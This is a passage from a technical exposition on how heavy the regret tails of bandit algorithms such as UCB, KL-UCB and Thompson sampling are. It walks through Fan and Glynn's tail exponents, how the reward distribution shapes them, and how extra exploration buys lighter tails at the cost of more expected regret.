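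The lower bound above is for a run that goes wrong for almost its whole length, but it also implies bounds for smaller losses. In a run of a million rounds, the chance of more than 1,000 plays of arm 2 is at least the chance that arm 2 takes more than 1,000 of the first 1,100 rounds. The lower bound for a horizon of 1,100 puts the latter chance at roughly 1/1,000 on the logarithmic scale. Applying that bound to the longer run assumes that the algorithm makes its early choices in the same way whatever the horizon. This is true in Fan and Glynn's setting because they define an algorithm as a single rule for all rounds.

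Markov's inequality is too weak to match the lower bound when x is only a power of log T. At x = (log T)², for example, it gives a probability of at most 8/log T, while the lower bound is about 1/(log T)². For KL-UCB, Fan and Glynn instead bounded the best arm's index directly and found that the 1/x rate is correct when x is at least (log T)^(1+γ). They did not analyse deviations of order log T.

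### Ten thousand rounds are not many

An exponent describes the limit as T grows, and for a gap of 0.5, T must be very large to approach that limit. In the last row of the table, arm 1 is allowed 0.0008 log T plays, which is less than one play until T reaches about 10^543. At T = 10,000, the lowest altered mean that allows one play is about −4.3, for which the exponent is −1.25.

For UCB, we can estimate the probability by assuming that arm 2's average has settled at 0. The algorithm then returns to arm 1 when that arm's index reaches about 0, which happens around round 10,000 if its first reward is −4.3. The probability of a first reward that low is about 8 in 10 million for an arm with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Adding the corresponding probabilities for two plays, three plays and so on gives a total of at most 14 in 10 million.

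On this problem with T = 10,000, UCB's regret is nearly 5,000 in about one run in a million. If the theorem gave a probability of exactly 1/T, this would happen in one run in 10,000. One in a million is T^−1.5, and by the same calculation the exponent is still about −1.24 at T = 10¹².

This is consistent with the theorem, which ignores any factor that changes more slowly than a power of T. One such factor is exp(−Δ√(2 log T)), which is about 0.12 at T = 10,000 when the gap Δ is 0.5. The factor is closer to 1 when the gap is smaller, and in simulations with a gap of 0.1, Fan and Glynn found exponents near −1 within several thousand rounds.

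The hidden factors also differ between algorithms. Thompson sampling with a flat prior is also optimized for these rewards. After one play of arm 1 with a very low reward, it plays that arm again only when a draw from a normal distribution centred on that reward exceeds a draw for arm 2. A calculation like the one for UCB gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that a poor first reward stops the algorithm from playing arm 1 for 10,000 rounds. That is roughly ten times the probability for UCB at this horizon, although the two algorithms have the same exponent and the same leading term in their expected regret.

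### The arm that a failed run settles on

With more than two arms, a failed run usually settles on the second-best. The third-best arm is played in most rounds only if both better arms give poor early rewards. Rewards from different arms are independent, so the two likelihood ratios multiply and the exponent doubles. In general, Fan and Glynn show that the probability of playing the i-th best arm more than x times is at least about x^(−(i − 1)), and they prove that this exponent is exact for KL-UCB.

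Suppose there are three Gaussian arms, and the two worse ones have gaps of 0.1 and 2. Under KL-UCB, the probability of losing nearly 0.1T is about 1/T, and the probability of losing nearly 2T is about 1/T², again ignoring slower factors. The exponent of the tail depends only on the best two arms, although every worse arm contributes to expected regret.

Fan and Glynn prove that the worse arms' averages stay accurate in runs with large regret by comparing two small probabilities. For any x from (log T)^(1+γ) to (1 − γ)T, the probability that a worse arm gets more than x plays falls no faster than a power of T. The probability that an average over that many plays is off by a fixed amount ε is at most about exp(−c(log T)^(1+γ)) for some constant c, so it falls faster than any power of T. The share of large-regret runs with inaccurate averages therefore shrinks to zero as T grows.

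In the two-armed example with T = 10,000, the average of 5,000 or more rewards from arm 2 is off by 0.1 or more with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. UCB gets stuck in about one run in a million, so arm 2's average is that far off in at most about 3 in 100,000 of the stuck runs.

Fan and Glynn's conclusion that large regret must come from underestimating the best arm holds for algorithms that choose arms by their estimates, as UCB does, but it does not follow from the definition of an optimized algorithm alone. Suppose we modify UCB so that at each round 2^k, it has probability 1/(k·2^k) of ignoring its data and playing one randomly chosen arm until round 2^(k+1). The expected number of rounds this wastes is at most the sum of 1/k over the powers of two up to T, which grows only as log log T. The modified algorithm is therefore still optimized, but its regret can be a constant fraction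 of T even when all its estimates are accurate.

### Variance and higher moments

Because the tail is heavy, a low average does not keep the variance low. Runs with more than T/2 plays of the worse arm have a probability of about 1/T, so they contribute about T² × 1/T = T to the second moment of the number of plays. More generally, Fan and Glynn prove that for any δ above 0, the average of N₂(T)^(1+δ) grows at least as fast as T^δ′ for every δ′ below δ. For the average itself, δ is 0 and the result gives no polynomial lower bound, so the average can be logarithmic.

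The second moment grows faster than (log T)², even though the number of plays is close to a constant times log T in almost every run and the central limit theorem for regret gives a variance proportional to log T. Both of those results describe what happens with probability approaching 1, so they hold even if a vanishing share of runs goes arbitrarily badly, but such runs can still increase the moments.

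At moderate horizons, stuck runs may add little to the variance of the regret. With a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, the central limit theorem gives a variance of about 295. UCB gets stuck with a probability of about one in a million and then loses nearly 5,000, which adds only about 25 to the variance. At T = 10⁸, the central limit theorem gives about 590. A stuck run now loses 50 million, and its probability, estimated the same way, is about 3 in 100 billion. This adds about 75,000 to the variance, well over a hundred times the contribution of the ordinary runs.

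An experimenter would not see this in simulations. In 1,000 runs of that length, the chance of even one stuck run would be about 3 in 100 million, so the measured standard deviation would be close to the central limit value of 24, while the true standard deviation would be more than ten times larger.

### The optimal constant and the class of problems

The exponent of −1 depends on the constant in the Lai-Robbins bound, which determines how many times the algorithm plays arm 1 in the altered problem, and so how far the likelihood ratio falls. If an algorithm played every worse arm twice as often as necessary, the same argument would guarantee only that linear regret has a probability of at least about 1/T². This lower bound is still a power of T, as it is for any algorithm with logarithmic expected regret on every problem in the class. A looser form of the argument shows that all consistent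 algorithms have heavy-tailed regret.

The lower bound also depends on the class of problems. It comes close to 1/T only because the algorithm must be optimal however low an arm's mean is, which lets us make the altered mean as low as we like. Suppose an experimenter knew that all means lay between −1 and 1 and needed optimality only on those problems. With true means of 0.5 and 0, the lowest altered mean would be −1, and the lower bound would fall to T^(−2.25). Ordinary UCB would not benefit, since it doesn't use this knowledge, but the theorem would no longer rule out an optimized algorithm with a lighter tail.

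Fan and Glynn also assume that no two arms have the same mean. If two arms tied for best, both would have to give unusually low rewards before a run settled on a worse one, and the lower bound would be about 1/T². The theorem also keeps the gaps between means fixed as T grows, so it does not cover nearly equal arms whose gap is of order 1/√T.

Fan and Glynn gave a full proof of the lower bound for families with one distribution for each mean, such as Gaussian rewards with a known variance. In many practical problems the experimenter knows less, sometimes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Fan and Glynn stated a general version of the bound for such cases, and Panda and Agrawal (2026) wrote out the proof in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. These broader classes contain many distributions with the same mean, so the relevant measure of evidence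 is the smallest divergence from the altered arm to any distribution in the class whose mean is at least that of the second-best arm. The true best arm is one of those distributions, so the smallest divergence cannot exceed the divergence to the best arm. The ratio that sets the exponent is therefore at least 1, and no class gives a lower bound heavier than 1/x.

Markov's inequality limits the exponent to −1 or below, but this leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds when the ratio stays above 1. Panda and Agrawal extended a version of KL-UCB to a broad collection of such classes and proved that it attains the optimal constant. They also proved what they describe as the first upper bound on the regret tail of an asymptotically optimal algorithm outside parametric families. This bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly when the class is discrimination equivalent, and a sharper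 version matches it for rewards that take finitely many values.

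## How the reward distribution sets the heaviness of the tail

With Gaussian rewards, an optimized algorithm has a tail exponent of −1 however far apart the arms are. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, KL-UCB has an exponent of −1.32. Both values come from one formula. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the means of the best and second-best arms, and let d(z, μ) be the KL divergence from the distribution with mean z to the one with mean μ. The exponent is −κ, where

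κ = inf d(z, μ₁) / d(z, μ₂), over all possible means z below μ₂.

In a failed run, the best arm's early rewards look like those of an arm with mean z. The numerator measures how improbable each such reward is. The denominator measures how strongly each one suggests that the arm is worse than the second-best arm, so when it is large, a few rewards are enough to make the algorithm stop playing the best arm. The infimum therefore corresponds to the most likely way for a run to fail. For families with one distribution per mean, Fan and Glynn proved that no optimized algorithm has a lighter tail than the one this infimum gives, and that KL-UCB has exactly that tail.

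The ratio is always above 1 because z is further from μ₁ than from μ₂. Fan and Glynn show that it comes closest to 1 as z approaches the lowest possible mean, so discrimination equivalence means that the limit there is 1 for every pair of means. Ruling out a mean of μ₂ would then take about as many samples from a very poor arm as ruling out a mean of μ₁.

### How bad a single reward can look

Gaussian rewards satisfy the condition because they can be arbitrarily low, but bounded rewards can satisfy it too. One of Fan and Glynn's examples is the family of distributions obtained by multiplying the uniform density on [0, 1] by e^(θx) and rescaling. These distributions put more weight on high rewards when θ is positive and on low ones when it is negative.

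For two arms from this family with means 0.6 and 0.5, an altered mean of 0.01 gives divergences of about 4.27 and 3.61, a ratio of 1.18. An altered mean of 0.000001 gives about 13.49 and 12.82, a ratio of 1.05. As the altered mean approaches 0, both divergences grow without limit while their difference stays near 0.67, so their ratio approaches 1.

Here, a single low reward can make KL-UCB stop playing the better arm. Suppose the worse arm's index has settled at 0.5 and the better arm's first reward is x, very close to 0. That reward provides about log(1/x) − 1 of evidence against a mean of 0.5. If x is below 1/(eT), KL-UCB does not play the better arm again until round T. For T = 10,000, this threshold is about 0.00004, and a reward this low has a probability of about 2 in 100,000. For the arm to go unplayed ten times as long, the reward must be ten times smaller, which is ten times less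 likely, so the exponent is −1.

Bernoulli arms with the same two means behave differently because the worst possible reward, a failure, is quite common. A failure has a probability of 0.5 on the worse arm, so each one gives only log 2, or 0.69, of evidence against a success rate of 0.5, and no reward can give more. The likeliest way to fail is therefore the streak of failures described earlier, and the exponent is

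−log(1 − p₁) / log(1 − p₂) = −0.92/0.69 = −1.32.

The same reasoning applies whenever the lowest possible reward has positive probability. As z approaches that reward, d(z, μ) approaches minus the logarithm of the reward's probability under mean μ, which is finite and larger for the better arm. Fan and Glynn prove that if rewards have a lowest possible value, the family is discrimination equivalent exactly when that value has zero probability. Most continuous families are therefore discrimination equivalent, and most discrete ones are not.

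If rewards have no lower limit, it is enough that very low rewards become rare faster than exponentially, as they do for the Gaussian. Fan and Glynn give exponential distributions on the negative numbers as an example of a family that fails this test. Such rewards could be the delays on two computer servers, counted as losses, with averages of 1 second and 2 seconds. A delay longer than w seconds has a probability of e^(−w) on the faster server and e^(−w/2) on the slower one. The logarithm of the first probability is always twice that of the second, so the ratio never gets below 2 and the exponent is −2. The ratio stays at 2 because the two distributions differ in scale, whereas two Gaussian arms differ by a shift, which has little effect on the ratio when rewards are very low.

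The exponent also depends on the sign of the rewards. If the same exponential distributions describe sale sizes, the lowest possible reward is 0, which has zero probability, and the exponent is −1.

| Rewards | Exponent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known variance | −1 | any two means: −1 |
| Uniform on 0 to 1, reweighted by e^(θx) | −1 | any two means: −1 |
| Exponential, positive | −1 | any two means: −1 |
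| Bernoulli | −log(1 − p₁)/log(1 − p₂) | 0.6 and 0.5: −1.32 |
| Poisson | −μ₁/μ₂ | 3 and 2: −1.5 |
| Exponential, negative | −μ₂/μ₁ | −1 and −2: −2 |

Fan and Glynn work out four of these cases. The rows for Poisson and positive exponential rewards follow from their formula.

### Nearly equal arms

The tail is lighter only when the arms are clearly different. In every family, as μ₂ approaches μ₁, the two divergences become equal and κ falls to 1. Fan and Glynn conclude that each family contains problems on which an optimized algorithm's exponent is arbitrarily close to −1. For success rates of 0.51 and 0.5, the exponent is −1.03. This fragility is weaker than in the Gaussian case because it affects only some problems in the family.

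The exponent depends on the success rates themselves, not only on the gap between them. Rates of 0.02 and 0.01, which are realistic for clicks on two advertisements, also differ by 0.01, but their exponent is −2.01. When both rates are low, κ is close to the ratio of the higher rate to the lower.

A heavy tail also matters less at ordinary horizons when the arms are nearly equal. For arms with mean rewards 0.51 and 0.5 and T = 10,000, the Lai-Robbins rate gives about 46,000 plays of the worse arm, which is more than the number of rounds, so the algorithm doesn't have time to tell the arms apart. Even a run that always plays the worse arm has a regret of only 100. The tail exponent describes runs long enough for the algorithm to usually tell the arms apart.

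A consistent algorithm cannot explore less than the Lai-Robbins rate. If it did, then on some problem with nearly equal arms its regret would have a tail heavier than 1/x, and its expected regret would grow as a power of T. Fan and Glynn use this argument to give a new proof of the Lai-Robbins bound.

### Why KL-UCB does no worse than the formula

For an optimized algorithm, Markov's inequality shows only that the tail exponent is −1 or below. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the exponent could still be anywhere from −1.32 to −1. Fan and Glynn determine it for KL-UCB by tracking the algorithm's indices.

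Suppose KL-UCB has played the worse of two arms x times and then chooses it again. The worse arm's index must then be at least as high as the better arm's. So either the worse arm's index is still noticeably above that arm's mean, μ₂, or the better arm's index has fallen almost to μ₂ at some time after round x.

Once the worse arm has been played x times, with x at least (log T)^(1+γ), its bonus is close to zero. Its index can then stay high only if its mean reward is still overestimated, and the probability of that falls exponentially in x.

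That leaves the better arm's index. After m plays with an average of y, the index is as low as μ₂ in round x only if m · d(y, μ₂) is at least log x. A standard large-deviation bound limits the probability of so low an average to exp(−m · d(y, μ₁)). Since d(y, μ₁) is at least κ times d(y, μ₂), this is at most

exp(−κ log x) = x^(−κ).

The same bound applies for every m, whether the poor average comes from a few terrible rewards or a longer run of poor ones. Values of m beyond a multiple of log x add very little, because a poor average over that many plays is much less likely. Summing over m therefore multiplies the bound by a factor of order log x, which does not change the exponent.

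### A third arm can make large losses rarer

With more than two arms, the exponents for all the arms better than the i-th add up, as they do for Gaussian rewards:

κᵢ = Σ inf d(z, μⱼ) / d(z, μᵢ),

where the sum runs over the i − 1 better arms and each infimum is over means z below μᵢ. KL-UCB plays the i-th best arm more than x times with a probability of about x^(−κᵢ). The second-best arm always has the smallest κᵢ, so the top two arms set the exponent of the regret tail.

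This exponent can be misleading when the top two arms are close. Suppose an experimenter with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 adds a third option with a rate of 0.59. The exponent rises from −1.32 to −1.03, so the tail is formally heavier. But a run that settles on the new arm loses only 0.01 per round. To lose more than 0.05T, the algorithm has to play the arm at 0.5 in a large share of rounds, so both better arms must do badly. The exponent for this is

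−(0.92 + 0.89)/0.69 = −2.61.

At T = 10,000, ignoring slower factors, the extra arm reduces the probability of such a loss from about 5 in a million to about 4 in 100 billion. The tail exponent is defined only for losses up to some fixed fraction of T, which has to be below 0.01 in this example. For losses of a particular size, the relevant arms are the ones that can cause them.

### Rewards of unknown shape

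In all these families, the mean determines the whole distribution. For broader classes, such as all rewards between 0 and some maximum, Panda and Agrawal use the Generalized KL-inf-UCB algorithm.

It compares an arm's recorded rewards with every distribution in the class the experimenter allows. The arm's index is the highest mean of any distribution whose divergence from the record is at most f/n, where n is the number of plays. The threshold f is

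log t + 2 log log t + g(n),

and g(n) grows with the logarithm of n. With Bernoulli rewards, KL-UCB has to estimate one number, whereas this algorithm estimates a whole distribution, and g(n) allows for the extra error.

The algorithm's optimal constant and its tail bound both depend on two conditions on the class of reward distributions. First, the chance that the evidence from an arm's rewards against its true mean ever exceeds g(n) + u must be at most e^(−u). Second, the evidence against a mean that is too high must seldom fall well below its expected value. Both conditions hold for all distributions on a known bounded interval. They also hold for distributions that can produce very large rewards, provided the experimenter knows a bound on the average of |X|^(1+ε) for some ε > 0.

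Panda and Agrawal prove that the probability of the algorithm playing the i-th best arm more than x times has a tail exponent of at most −(i − 1). For the second-best arm, the upper bound is therefore 1/x, up to slower factors, whatever the gap between its mean and the best arm's. When a run goes wrong, the best arm's index falls close to the second-best arm's mean, but the proof uses only the fact that the index falls below the best arm's own mean. By the first condition, the chance of this after round x is about 1/x. The bound doesn't depend on the gap because this step discards it, although the gap is what makes the Bernoulli tail lighter.

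The bound is exact for a discrimination-equivalent class, but Panda and Agrawal know of no such class beyond Fan and Glynn's one-parameter families. They show that the two broad classes above are not discrimination equivalent, using a pair of Bernoulli arms for bounded rewards. A Bernoulli arm produces only zeros and ones, even in a misleading record, so the ratio is the same as before. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, an algorithm that allows for every distribution between 0 and 1 has an exponent between −1.32 and −1. At T = 10,000, these limits correspond to 5 and 100 failures per million runs.

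The other example makes the gap between the bounds as wide as possible. The best arm always gives a reward of exactly 1, and the other arm is Bernoulli. The best arm can never have a run of low rewards, so the lower bound on the probability of failure is trivial, yet the general upper bound is still about 1/x. If the class contains only rewards between 0 and 1, this upper bound is far too high, because the best arm's index is always 1, while the other arm's index drops below 1 after its first reward of 0 and stays there.

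The gap closes if rewards can take only finitely many known values, such as one to five stars. Panda and Agrawal then use Sanov's theorem, which bounds the probability that m rewards produce a misleading record. With s possible values, this probability is at most

(m + 1)^s · exp(−m · D),

where D is the smallest divergence from any such record to the true distribution. This keeps the distance between the arms in the calculation, and the resulting upper bound matches the lower bound exactly. An experimenter who knows that rewards are always 0 or 1 gets −1.32 again. For bounded rewards in general, and for rewards with a bounded moment, the correct exponent is still unknown.

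### A few thousand simulated rounds

An exponent is a limit as T grows, so it might not describe experiments of realistic length. Fan and Glynn tested this by simulating KL-UCB on problems that match its assumptions. In three Bernoulli experiments, the worse arm had a success rate of 0.4. For each one, they plotted log P(N₂(T) > x) / log x for x from 5% to 95% of the horizon. This ratio should level off at the predicted exponent.

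| Better arm | Horizon | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 10,000 | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | −1.36 |
| 0.525 | 3,400 | −1.46 |

The curves approached the predicted values in all three cases and were clearly below −1. At the Lai-Robbins rate, the algorithm plays the worse arm in about 8% of rounds in an ordinary run of these experiments, so most of the plotted range is well beyond normal behaviour. At the upper end of that range, the predicted probability is about 1 in 100,000 in each experiment, so observing a hundred such runs takes about ten million simulations.

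For Gaussian arms with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and 0, the predicted exponent is −1, and the simulated values approached it by a horizon of 7,000. This is a weaker test because, at the Lai-Robbins rate, the worse arm already gets about 1,770 plays in an ordinary run, a quarter of the total, so only the upper part of the range is really the tail. That part is still informative because the probability that the worse arm takes 80% of the rounds is about 3 in a million under the normal approximation and about 2 in 10,000 under 1/x.

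The simulations resolve the objection for Bernoulli arms with gaps of about 0.1, and less fully for Gaussian ones. Bernoulli arms approach their limit quickly because the algorithm is most likely to fail through a short streak of ordinary rewards, such as 13 zeros in a row. The Gaussian limit depends on increasingly extreme first rewards, which are unlikely in a short run. With a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, the estimate for UCB in the previous section corresponds to an exponent of about −1.5, so the limit of −1 greatly overstates the risk in that case.

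The limit indicates how much a longer run reduces the probability of linear regret, even where it is inaccurate at a single horizon. Once the exponent is close to its limit, a horizon ten times longer makes linear regret ten times less likely for Gaussian arms and 21 times less likely for Bernoulli arms with means 0.6 and 0.5.

### Thompson sampling

Fan and Glynn's lower bound holds for every optimized algorithm, so it applies to Thompson sampling whenever Thompson sampling attains the Lai-Robbins constant. Korda, Kaufmann and Munos (2013) proved in *Thompson Sampling for 1-Dimensional Exponential Family Bandits* that Thompson sampling attains this constant for one-parameter exponential families, including all those in the table of exponents, if it starts from the Jeffreys prior. This standard prior does not depend on how one writes the parameter, and it is flat for a Gaussian mean.

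For discrimination-equivalent families this settles the exponent at −1, because Markov's inequality rules out a heavier tail.

For Bernoulli arms, nobody has proved an upper bound for Thompson sampling that matches Fan and Glynn's for KL-UCB. As part of their proof, Korda and colleagues do show that, for any b between 0 and 1, the probabilities that the best arm has been played at most t^b times by round t have a finite sum over all t. An arm's play count never decreases, so a run with so few plays of the best arm by round t also contributes to many earlier terms of the sum. The probability of such a run is therefore at most of order 1/t. Markov's inequality gives the same power, so for success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 the proven range for the power remains −1.32 to −1.

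A rough calculation suggests −1.32. With a uniform prior, after m failures and no successes, a draw for the better arm exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly 2^(−(m+1)). The draws for the worse arm are close to 0.5 by then, so each further failure doubles the average wait before the better arm is tried again, as it does under KL-UCB. After 13 failures, the chance of another try is about 1 in 16,000 per round. Records that include some successes lead to the same trade-off, in which stronger evidence against the better arm is also less likely to occur. A proof would have to control the algorithm's random draws together with the rewards over the whole run.

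Recent work on Thompson sampling has mostly addressed properties other than the tail of its regret. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) enlarges the posterior variance by a logarithmic factor, which makes the estimated means approximately normal and ordinary confidence intervals valid but increases regret by a logarithmic factor. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) bounds the expected number of plays of each worse arm under a similar change. Markov's inequality gives a tail exponent of −1 at best from a bound on an average, so this result cannot show whether the wider posterior also makes disastrous runs rarer. Panda and Agrawal list the fragility of Thompson sampling as a question for future work.

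## Lighter tails from more exploration

KL-UCB leaves an arm unplayed for x rounds once that arm's rewards provide about log x of evidence that it is worse than another. A larger exploration bonus raises this threshold. Misleading evidence against the best arm then reaches the threshold less often, so runs with very large regret become rarer. But the algorithm must also collect more evidence against the arms that really are worse, which adds regret in every run.

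### The first bounds on the tail

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning bandit algorithms in stochastic environments*, were the first to analyse how far a bandit algorithm's regret strays from its average. They found, "rather unexpectedly", that under UCB algorithms the probability of regret far above the average falls only polynomially. The journal version, *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (2009), makes an exception for problems in which every reward from the best arm is higher than the second-best arm's mean, so the best arm's observed average always stays above that mean. For other problems, they warned that UCB might not suit a risk-averse decision maker.

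Their analysis includes rewards between 0 and 1 and a bonus of √(ρ log t / n), where n is the arm's number of plays and UCB1 has ρ = 2. Salomon and Audibert (2011) restate the result in *Robustness of anytime bandit policies*. For every ρ above 1/2 there are constants C and C′ such that, on every problem with a unique best arm and at every horizon,

P(R(T) ≥ C log T / Δ) ≤ C′ / (log T)^(2ρ − 1).

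Here R(T) is realised regret and Δ is the smallest gap. The power is 3 for UCB1. A lower bound of the same form holds on most problems, so the tail does decay this slowly on them. If ρ is below 1/2, even the expected regret is no longer logarithmic.

The exponent 2ρ − 1 comes from the confidence level behind the bonus. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of bounded rewards is far from its mean. It implies that, after a given number of plays, an arm's index in round t is below its true mean with probability at most t^(−2ρ), or t⁻⁴ for UCB1. Other versions of UCB have similar confidence levels. According to *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), the index of UCB-V, which uses each arm's observed variance, is below the true mean with probability at most 3t^(−ζ), where ζ sets the amount of exploration.

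*Demonstration Experiments* (2026) gives a general version of the next step. After some number u of plays, a worse arm's confidence interval is narrower than the gap, so any further play requires a failed interval. If each arm's interval fails in round t with probability at most ψ(t), the probability that the worse arm is played more than u + q times is at most twice the integral of ψ from u + q to T. With ψ(t) = t^(−2ρ), the integral is at most (u + q)^(−(2ρ − 1)) / (2ρ − 1). Since u is of order log T, this bound decays as a power of log T for regret just above the ordinary level and as a power of T for linear regret.

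Later accounts can seem to disagree because they refer to different sizes of regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi noted the polynomial probability for regret of order T. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) reports that without knowing the horizon, not even a polynomial rate is possible, which is true for regret just above order log T.

### Knowing when the run will end

Salomon and Audibert proved that if rewards can have any distribution between 0 and 1, an algorithm that does not use the horizon cannot improve the bound at that level by replacing (log T)^(2ρ − 1) with a function that grows faster than every power of log T.

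One of their examples has a first arm that always pays 0.5 and a second that pays 1 with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and 0 otherwise. If the second arm's rate is 1/4, a good algorithm plays it only about log N times in the first N rounds, up to a constant. If the rate is 3/4, those few plays can still pay as poorly as they would at 1/4, with a probability that falls as a power of N. The algorithm then plays the first arm in nearly all of the first N rounds. If N is a large enough multiple of log T, these plays already exceed the C log T allowed for a run of length T, and the probability of this falls only as a power of log T.

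An algorithm that uses the horizon can avoid this, because it does not have to keep its regret low in case the run ends at round N. Audibert and his co-authors proposed UCB-H, which replaces log t in UCB1's bonus with log T. For a run of 10,000 rounds, its bonus in round 100 is √2 times UCB1's. They proved that its regret exceeds a multiple of log T with probability at most of order 1/T. Ignoring constants, that is 1 in 10,000 at this horizon, compared with about 1 in 800 for UCB1. UCB-H mainly improves the bound for losses of intermediate size, since UCB1's bound on the probability of linear regret already falls as a power of T.

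Salomon and Audibert go further and state that UCB-H achieves T^(−β) for every β above 0. This requires the constant in the bonus to increase with β. Suppose two Bernoulli arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the better one fails in its first 8 log T plays. Its index under UCB-H is then 0.5 and stays there while the arm goes unplayed, because the bonus does not depend on the round. A slightly longer streak keeps the algorithm on the worse arm until the end. Such a streak has probability about 0.4^(8 log T), or T^(−7.3), so β cannot exceed about 7.3. With a bonus of √(ρ log T / n), summing the failure probabilities of all the confidence intervals gives β = 2ρ − 1.

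Salomon and Audibert proved that even an algorithm that knows the horizon T cannot make the probability of playing a worse arm i more than C log T / Δᵢ² times fall faster than every power of T on all problems with rewards between 0 and 1. They expected the same to be true of realised regret but did not prove it. Realised regret can be small despite many plays of a worse arm if that arm happens to give high rewards.

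Knowing the best arm's mean μ* is more useful. Salomon and Audibert's GCL\* algorithm plays the arm with the smallest score n(μ* − m)², where n is the number of times the arm has been played and m is its average reward. The score is zero if m is above μ*. Suppose the arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the better arm fails on its first 13 plays. Its score is then 13 × 0.36 = 4.68. The worse arm's score rises by about 0.01 per play, so the better arm gets another turn after about 470 rounds, compared with 8,200 under KL-UCB. Twenty-six failures only double the wait. GCL\* can infer from the worse arm's rewards that it is not the best, which KL-UCB cannot do without knowing μ*. The bound of T^(−β) does hold for GCL\* for every β, even though the algorithm does not use the horizon.

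### Dividing the divergence by 1 + b

Fan and Glynn introduced a version of KL-UCB with an adjustable tail. In round t, the index of an arm with average m after n plays is the largest z that satisfies

d(m, z) / (1 + b) ≤ log(1 + t log² t) / n,

where b is 0 or more. Ordinary KL-UCB has b = 0. (The factor log² t inside the logarithm adds only a term of order log log t.) For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the index is

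m + √(2(1 + b) log(1 + t log² t) / n),

so the bonus grows with the square root of 1 + b.

Dividing the divergence makes the algorithm need 1 + b times as much evidence before it stops playing an arm. In the Bernoulli example with b = 1, the better arm must fail on its first 26 plays, instead of its first 13, for the algorithm to avoid it until about round 8,200. The probability of these initial failures falls from about 7 in a million to the square of that, about 5 in 100 billion.

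The proof of the tail bound for KL-UCB still works when log x is replaced by (1 + b) log x. The tail exponent is therefore −(1 + b)κ, where κ is the ratio of divergences that determines the exponent for ordinary KL-UCB. Since κ is at least 1, the exponent is at most −(1 + b) on every problem in the class. Fan and Glynn prove this uniformly for x between (log T)^(1+γ) and (1 − γ)T.

With the Gaussian divergence, the guarantee also extends to any rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with the same variance, and with the Bernoulli divergence, it extends to any rewards between 0 and 1. In both cases, the original family's upper bound on the probability of an unusually low average still holds.

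UCB1 is an algorithm of this kind. By Hoeffding's lemma, rewards between 0 and 1 are sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 1/4. The matching divergence is 2(m − z)², and UCB1's bonus corresponds to dividing it by 4, so b = 3. Its tail exponent on bounded rewards is therefore −4 or steeper, one power of x better than the 2009 bound. The older bound is weaker because its proof sums failure probabilities over every round after x, even though the best arm's record hardly changes while the algorithm is not playing it. Fan and Glynn instead sum over the number of times the arm could have been played, and only about log x of these counts matter.

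The cost is a proportional increase in the plays of every worse arm. An arm with mean μᵢ loses its turn once n · d(μᵢ, μ*) / (1 + b) reaches about log T, and Fan and Glynn prove that

E[Nᵢ(T)] / log T → (1 + b) / d(μᵢ, μ*).

Setting b = 1 doubles regret on an ordinary run and roughly squares the probability of linear regret. The same trade-off occurs in explore-then-commit when the trial length is of order log T.

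### Why the extra plays are unavoidable

Fan and Glynn's Proposition 6 shows that no algorithm can get the lighter tail with less exploration. Suppose that on every problem in a class, and for every worse arm and every fraction γ, the probability of more than γT plays falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) on the logarithmic scale. Then the expected number of plays of each worse arm, divided by log T, has a lower limit of at least (1 + b)/d(μᵢ, μ*).

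The proof reverses the change-of-measure argument that produced the heavy tail. Take Gaussian arms with variance 1 and means 0.5 and 0, and let b be 1. The formula requires about 147 plays of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds. Suppose an algorithm often makes only 100, and consider an altered problem in which the second arm's mean is just above 0.5, making it the better arm. Each play of that arm gives about 0.125 of evidence for distinguishing the two problems, or 12.5 in total. The same runs therefore occur in the altered problem with probability about exp(−12.5), or 4 in a million. In these runs the algorithm plays the first arm, which is now worse, 9,900 times, but it was supposed to keep the probability of that near T⁻², or 1 in 100 million.

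For the general proof, suppose that in a fixed share of runs the worse arm is played at most (1 − ε)(1 + b) log T / d(μᵢ, μ*) times. The altered mean can be close enough to μ* that the evidence per play is at most 1 + ε times d(μᵢ, μ*). The probability of linear regret in the altered problem is then at least about T to the power −(1 − ε²)(1 + b), which is too large. So the number of plays must reach nearly (1 + b) log T / d(μᵢ, μ*) in almost every run, and therefore on average. The argument works for any class of reward distributions with finite means if d(μᵢ, μ*) is replaced by the smallest divergence from the worse arm to any distribution in the class with a mean above μ*.

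With b = 0, the same argument is Fan and Glynn's new proof of the Lai-Robbins bound, because Markov's inequality implies that every consistent algorithm meets the condition of Proposition 6. We can therefore understand the logarithmic regret of an optimized algorithm as the regret required to keep the probability of linear regret down to about 1/T on every problem.

The words "on every problem" matter because the altered problem in the proof has two nearly equal arms. Suppose an experimenter wants a probability of T⁻² only when the gap is at least 0.5, and accepts consistency otherwise. In the example, the altered mean then has to be at least 1, and each play of the second arm gives 0.5 of evidence. By the same argument, the second arm now needs only 37 plays, fewer than the 74 that consistency already requires. For an arm with mean −2, the requirement would rise from about 3 plays to 4.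 Fan and Glynn's algorithm does not take advantage of this, because its b multiplies the plays of every worse arm by the same factor.

### What b costs over a run

Fan and Glynn simulated their algorithm on Gaussian arms with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and 0 over 7,000 rounds, with b set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The ratio log P(N₂(T) > x) / log x approached −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75, as predicted.

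Over a horizon this short, the extra exploration raises expected regret by less than the formula implies. If we set the two arms' indices equal at the end of the run, the worse arm gets about 960 plays with b = 0 and about 1,280 with b = 0.75, an increase of a third instead of three quarters. The increase is smaller because the better arm's bonus also grows with b, and after nearly 6,000 plays that bonus is still almost as large as the gap.

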